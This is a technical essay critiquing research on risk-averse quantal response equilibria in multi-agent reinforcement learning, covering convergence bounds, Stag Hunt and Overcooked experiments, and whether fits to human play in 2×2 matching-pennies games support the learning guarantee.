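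The limit on the discount factor starts from zero at ετ = 1/8, the threshold for a unique one-shot RQE with this pairing, and approaches 1 as ετ grows. So stationary RQE can be computed for any degree of patience, whatever the payoffs, but patient players must be extremely noisy or risk-averse. A discount factor of 0.99, common in reinforcement learning, requires ετ of about 10,000. Staying below these limits guarantees convergence, but repeated use of T might still converge above them.

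Zhang and Mazumdar present their algorithm as a form of Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of actions from experience. Each update moves Q part of the way towards TQ. But computing TQ requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving a game in every state, so the algorithm works from a known model rather than from experience. When T can be computed exactly, it is simpler to replace Q with TQ at each step, and the error then shrinks exponentially.

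### Too many states to list

An algorithm cannot store a table with an entry for every state when states are, for example, camera images. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, by Gonzales, Horwitz, Mazumdar and Ratliff, instead describes each combination of state and joint action by d numbers, called features. It assumes that payoffs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Its algorithm then estimates d weights per player and step, regardless of the number of states.

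In each episode the algorithm works backwards from the last step, using regression on past episodes to estimate Q_i from the features. To encourage the players to explore unfamiliar actions, it adds a bonus that is larger for combinations of features it has rarely seen. It treats these totals as payoffs, computes an approximate RQE in each state it needs, and plays that equilibrium.

Gonzales and colleagues measure performance by the most that any player could gain in each episode by switching to a noisy best reply. Averaged over K episodes, this gain is at most of order

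L_env·B·√(d³H³/K) + H[e_env + L_env(e_pol + e_eq)],

up to logarithmic factors. Here L_env measures how strongly errors in future values affect current ones, and B is the largest possible value. The three e terms are the errors in evaluating the risk of transitions, evaluating the risk of opponents' play, and solving the one-shot games.

The first part of the bound shrinks as the players gain experience, but the part due to solver error doesn't, so an inaccurate solver limits performance however long training lasts. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound.

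Noise makes the bound worse because the noise terms count towards the values. For entropy noise with A actions, B = H(1 + ε log A). (This ε is the inverse of the paper's, where a larger ε means less noise.) Since B grows with H, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows like d³H⁵. With five actions and ε = 1, the noise term multiplies that number by about seven.

The solver's error e_eq is at most of order B√(g/τ), where g is how far the solver is from an exact solution and τ increases with the players' risk aversion. When players are more risk-averse, a less exact solver therefore achieves the same error bound. The bound grows without limit as τ goes to 0. This must partly be a weakness of the proof, since QRE with enough noise are easy to compute even without risk aversion.

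The linearity assumption also fails more easily than the paper suggests. If players care only about expected future values, linear payoffs and transitions make Q_i linear in the features for every policy. Risk aversion towards transitions breaks this. With the entropic measure, for example, Q_i contains the logarithm of a linear function. Gonzales and colleagues separately assume that Q_i is linear at the equilibrium, but the algorithm also fits linear functions to Q_i for the policies it plays before reaching equilibrium.

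The paper also assumes that the equilibrium is unique. Its proof has to limit how many different value functions the algorithm could produce, and the preprint's outline shows that this step involves the map from estimated payoffs to equilibrium. If a small change in the estimates can make the solver jump to another equilibrium, that step is in doubt. But the paper's explicit bound is for entropic risk with logit noise, which doesn't guarantee a unique RQE at any level of noise and risk aversion.

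The Stag Hunt payoffs in the paper's first experiment show the problem. Two players each get 4 if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets 0. Played once with this pairing, ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the game has three symmetric equilibria, in which each player hunts the stag with probability above 99.99%, about 91%, or below 0.01%.

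### Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Gonzales and colleagues test their algorithm on a version of Stag Hunt in which agents move around a 9 × 9 grid, collect resources and then interact. They compare the algorithm at several values of τ with a risk-neutral version and with an earlier method that computes a Nash equilibrium in each state.

Agents with τ of at least 0.5 learned to hunt stags together, with team returns near 60. Agents with τ of at most 0.05 settled on hares, with returns near 20. The paper defines a larger τ as more risk aversion, so these results look reversed. However, the paper's discussion of the experiments describes the low-τ agents as more risk-averse, and the risk-neutral agents hunted stags, as the high-τ agents did. In the experiments, then, a smaller τ probably means more risk aversion.

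The researchers then made each agent's partner take a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction, with probability up to 0.3 or more. The cautious hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. This comparison divides each agent's return by what it earned with an undisturbed partner, which favours agents that earned little. An agent that earned 60 has to lose two thirds of its return before it does worse than one that earned 20 and lost nothing.

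The second environment, Overcooked, is a better test because caution barely lowers returns there. Two agents in a cramped kitchen fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it. The team earns a reward of 20 per dish and smaller rewards for intermediate steps. With their usual partners, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents earned similar returns, while the Nash agents learned more slowly and earned less. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. The Nash agents, the risk-neutral agents and the least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

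Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had trained with different algorithms and had never played together. Moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their Nash partners. Risk-neutral agents did about as well as the Nash agents, so the researchers attribute the advantage to risk aversion, not noise. But these figures compare two agents in the same kitchen, where one can earn more than its partner by doing more of the rewarded steps itself, even if the pair delivers no more soup. The tests with disturbed partners are stronger evidence of robustness, because they measure how much of its own return each agent keeps.

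## Whether people's choices fall in the tractable range

The learning guarantee applies to people only if their choices are noisy and risk-averse enough. Mazumdar and colleagues present evidence that this may be so. They report that risk-averse quantal response equilibria (RQE) inside the learning range, where ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1, match average human play to within 1% in 13 two-player games.

For each game, they chose noise and risk-aversion parameters that meet the learning condition and bring the equilibrium close to the observed frequencies. They tried both pairings, KL with the log-barrier and reverse KL with negative entropy. Their gradient descent runs differed by about 2%, so the solver's error may be larger than the 1% accuracy of the fit.

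The 13 games are easy to solve. All are versions of matching pennies with two actions per player. One player's best reply rises with the other's probability of playing a given action, while the second player's best reply falls, so each game has exactly one RQE at any level of noise and risk aversion. The fit matters only if the same parameters also describe how people play harder games.

### The experiments

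Twelve of the games come from *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008). Selten and Chmura recruited 864 students in Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight. In each group, four students always played the row role and four the column role, with random matching over 200 rounds. Players earned 1.6 euro cents per point. Each person played only one game, so we can't tell from the data whether an individual's noise and risk aversion stay the same from game to game.

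The other game comes from *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), the working version of their 2003 study. Each player has a safe action and a risky one. The table gives payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | L (safe) | R (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| U (safe) | 2.00, 1.60 | 1.60, 0.10 |
| D (risky) | 3.70, 2.00 | 0.10, 3.70 |

Six groups of 10 to 12 people played this game for ten rounds with random matching.

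### Fitting the game with safe and risky actions

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses U with probability 0.53 and the column player chooses L with probability 0.47. In practice, row players chose U 47% of the time and column players chose L 65% of the time. Given how the row players behaved, L paid about $0.20 less than R on average. Noise alone can't explain a preference for the worse action, and Goeree and colleagues prove that in any risk-neutral quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the column player chooses L at most half the time.

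An RQE can explain it. If both players have the same ε and τ, with entropic risk and log-barrier noise, one pair of values, ε ≈ $0.155 and τ ≈ 0.33 per dollar, matches both frequencies exactly. The column player then acts as if the row player chose U with probability 0.60 instead of 0.47, which makes L the better action.

For identical players, the learning guarantee requires ετ ≥ 1, but ετ is only 0.05 here. With reverse KL and entropy noise, ετ is about 0.10.

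To reach the learning range, the two players must have very different parameters. The row players took the risky action slightly more than half the time, so they can't be very cautious. With the first pairing, their choices limit ε_1τ_1 to 0.22. The column player then needs ε_2τ_2 of at least 4.6, as in this fit:

| | ε (dollars) | τ (per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| Row player | 1.25 | 0.175 |
| Column player | 1.13 | 4.05 |

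This column player is 23 times as risk-averse as the row player and acts as if U were 99.8% certain. That is hard to believe, because the two roles offer the same safe and risky payoffs and the experimenters recruited players for both from the same pools of students.

The same people also chose between lotteries, which provides a separate check. In each of ten choices, a safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paid $3.70 or $0.10, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10% to 100%. Someone with entropic risk aversion of τ = 0.33 would choose the safe lottery six times, which was the most common pattern. Someone with τ = 4.05 would choose it nine times, and only one of the 78 people classified did so. (This assumes that people are as wary of an opponent as of a lottery. They may be warier of opponents, but probably not by enough to close this gap.)

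### Concave utility is a different model

Goeree and colleagues modeled risk aversion with the concave utility function x^(1−r), where x is the money payoff, rather than with an imagined adversary, and added logit noise. They estimated r at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43 in three sets of matching pennies experiments, and at 0.31 from lottery choices. The equilibrium computed from the lottery estimates alone came close to the observed play. This is better evidence than a fit to that play would be, because the parameters came from a different task.

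But it is evidence for QRE with concave utility, which, like other forms of QRE, is not guaranteed to be tractable in every game. The estimate of r does give a rough idea of how large τ might be. For gambles of around $2, r = 0.44 corresponds to a τ of about 0.22 per dollar, which is close to the value from the shared fit and far below 4.05.

The noise estimates varied by a factor of 15 across the three sets of experiments, much more than the estimates of risk aversion, r. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures explain this variation. Both estimates would have to be stable for a guarantee that depends on the product of noise and risk aversion to carry over from one experiment to another.

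### Four parameters for two frequencies

The main problem with the 13-game result is that the model has four free parameters for each game, but each game provides only two average frequencies, so there are 52 parameters for 26 numbers across all the games. Each player's frequency gives one equation in that player's ε and τ, which usually has a curve of solutions.

In the game with safe and risky actions, the model can exactly match 53% of all possible pairs of frequencies. With noise alone, it can match only 3%, even if each player has a separate ε. Requiring the parameters to lie in the learning range lowers the 53% by less than two percentage points, so this condition hardly restricts what the model can fit.

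In fact, an exact fit inside the learning range exists for all 13 games, and one can see this from the observed frequencies without running an algorithm:

- The row players always chose the action with the higher expected payoff more than half the time. Noise with a little risk aversion can match that.
- The column players' frequency always lay between one half and the maximin strategy. Noise pulls a player towards the first and risk aversion towards the second, so one can raise τ_2 as far as one likes and adjust ε_2 to keep the fit exact.

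A large enough τ_2 always satisfies the learning condition, so the close fit shows that suitable parameters exist but not that people have them.

The first version of the paper also says that RQE fits human data better than risk-neutral QRE. RQE includes QRE as a limiting case, so it can hardly fit worse. Still, in four of the 13 games the column players clearly favoured the action with the lower expected payoff. RQE's extra parameters help explain these choices, which logit and log-barrier QRE can't produce at any noise level.

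### The dispute over how well QRE fits

Economists had already argued about free parameters in Selten and Chmura's twelve games. Selten and Chmura insisted on a single noise level for all the games, because a separate value for each would not predict anything. They compared QRE with Nash equilibrium and three other models:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, players best-reply to a sample of seven of their opponents' choices.
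- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they try each action six times and pick the one with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, they are drawn towards whichever action would have paid more, and losses count double.

All three fitted better than QRE, and Nash equilibrium came last.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, corrected errors in its calculations and concluded that Nash equilibrium fits worst and the other four models fit about equally well. They also found that, in other experiments, QRE and the sampling models fit better than impulse balance once they include loss aversion, as impulse balance already does.

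In their reply of the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion. In their tests, both sampling models still fitted significantly better than QRE over all twelve games. Adding loss aversion made the sampling models fit these games worse and did not significantly change QRE's overall fit.

They also noted that the best-fitting QRE parameter ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets in the comment, and asked what values chosen after seeing the data can teach us about behaviour. That question is harder to answer for the RQE fit, because it uses four new values for every game.

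### Holding the parameters fixed

A proper test would estimate noise and risk aversion in some games and use them to predict play in others. Mazumdar and colleagues don't attempt this, but Selten and Chmura's averages allow a rough version. Suppose again that both roles have the same ε and τ, with entropic risk and log-barrier noise. Exactly one pair of values then fits the two frequencies in each game.

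The twelve games form six pairs, each made up of a constant-sum game and a variant with the same Nash equilibrium. The table gives the frequencies of U and L, followed by the value of ετ that fits them.

| Games | Nash | Constant-sum game | ετ | Variant | ετ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.079, 0.690 | 0.03 | 0.141, 0.564 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.182, 0.727 | 0.217, 0.527 | 0.10 | 0.250, 0.586 | 0.04 |
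| 3 and 9 | 0.273, 0.909 | 0.198, 0.793 | 0.03 | 0.254, 0.827 | 0.02 |
| 4 and 10 | 0.364, 0.818 | 0.286, 0.736 | 0.02 | 0.366, 0.699 | 0.09 |
| 5 and 11 | 0.364, 0.727 | 0.327, 0.664 | 0.04 | 0.331, 0.652 | 0.01 |
| 6 and 12 | 0.455, 0.636 | 0.445, 0.596 | 0.30 | 0.439, 0.604 | 0.01 |

All of these values are below 1, the threshold for the learning guarantee, and all but one are below 1/8, the threshold that guarantees a unique equilibrium in every game. The estimate for game 6 is the least certain, because play there is close to even and changing each frequency by 0.01 can push ετ above 1. Reverse KL with entropy noise gives larger values of ετ, up to about 0.73 in game 1, but they are still below 1. The fitted τ also varies by a factor of about 15 between games, although all the subjects were students at the same university.

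The pairs also allow a test that needs no fitting. The variant adds a constant to the row player's payoffs whenever the column player chooses R, and to the column player's payoffs whenever the row player chooses U. This doesn't change what anyone gains by switching actions, so every QRE predicts the same play in both games. RQE players respond to the constants because the constants change which of the opponent's actions is worse for them. For any fixed ε and τ, RQE predicts that row players will choose U more often in the variant.

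Row players chose U more often in five of the six pairs, though in one of those the frequency rose by only 0.004, and in the sixth pair it fell by 0.006. This is some evidence for RQE over QRE. But kindness could have the same effect, because a row player who chooses U also gives the column player the constant. Impulse balance equilibrium predicts the rise too.

RQE is less successful at predicting the size of the change. In three pairs, ε and τ from the constant-sum game predict play in its variant better than assuming no change does. In one pair they do about as well, and in two they do worse. The parameters from game 3 predict that row players will choose U 26% of the time in game 9, and they chose it 25% of the time. The parameters from game 6 predict almost 60% in game 12, but the actual figure was 44%.

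A better test would follow the same people across several games. Melo and colleagues did this for QRE. In their experiment, 96 students played two or four card-matching games with three actions each, and the games differed only in the row player's payoffs. They assumed that players are risk-neutral. For RQE, one could estimate each person's ε and τ from some of the games and predict their choices in the rest. Using three actions would also help, because there would be two independent frequencies per player in each game instead of one.
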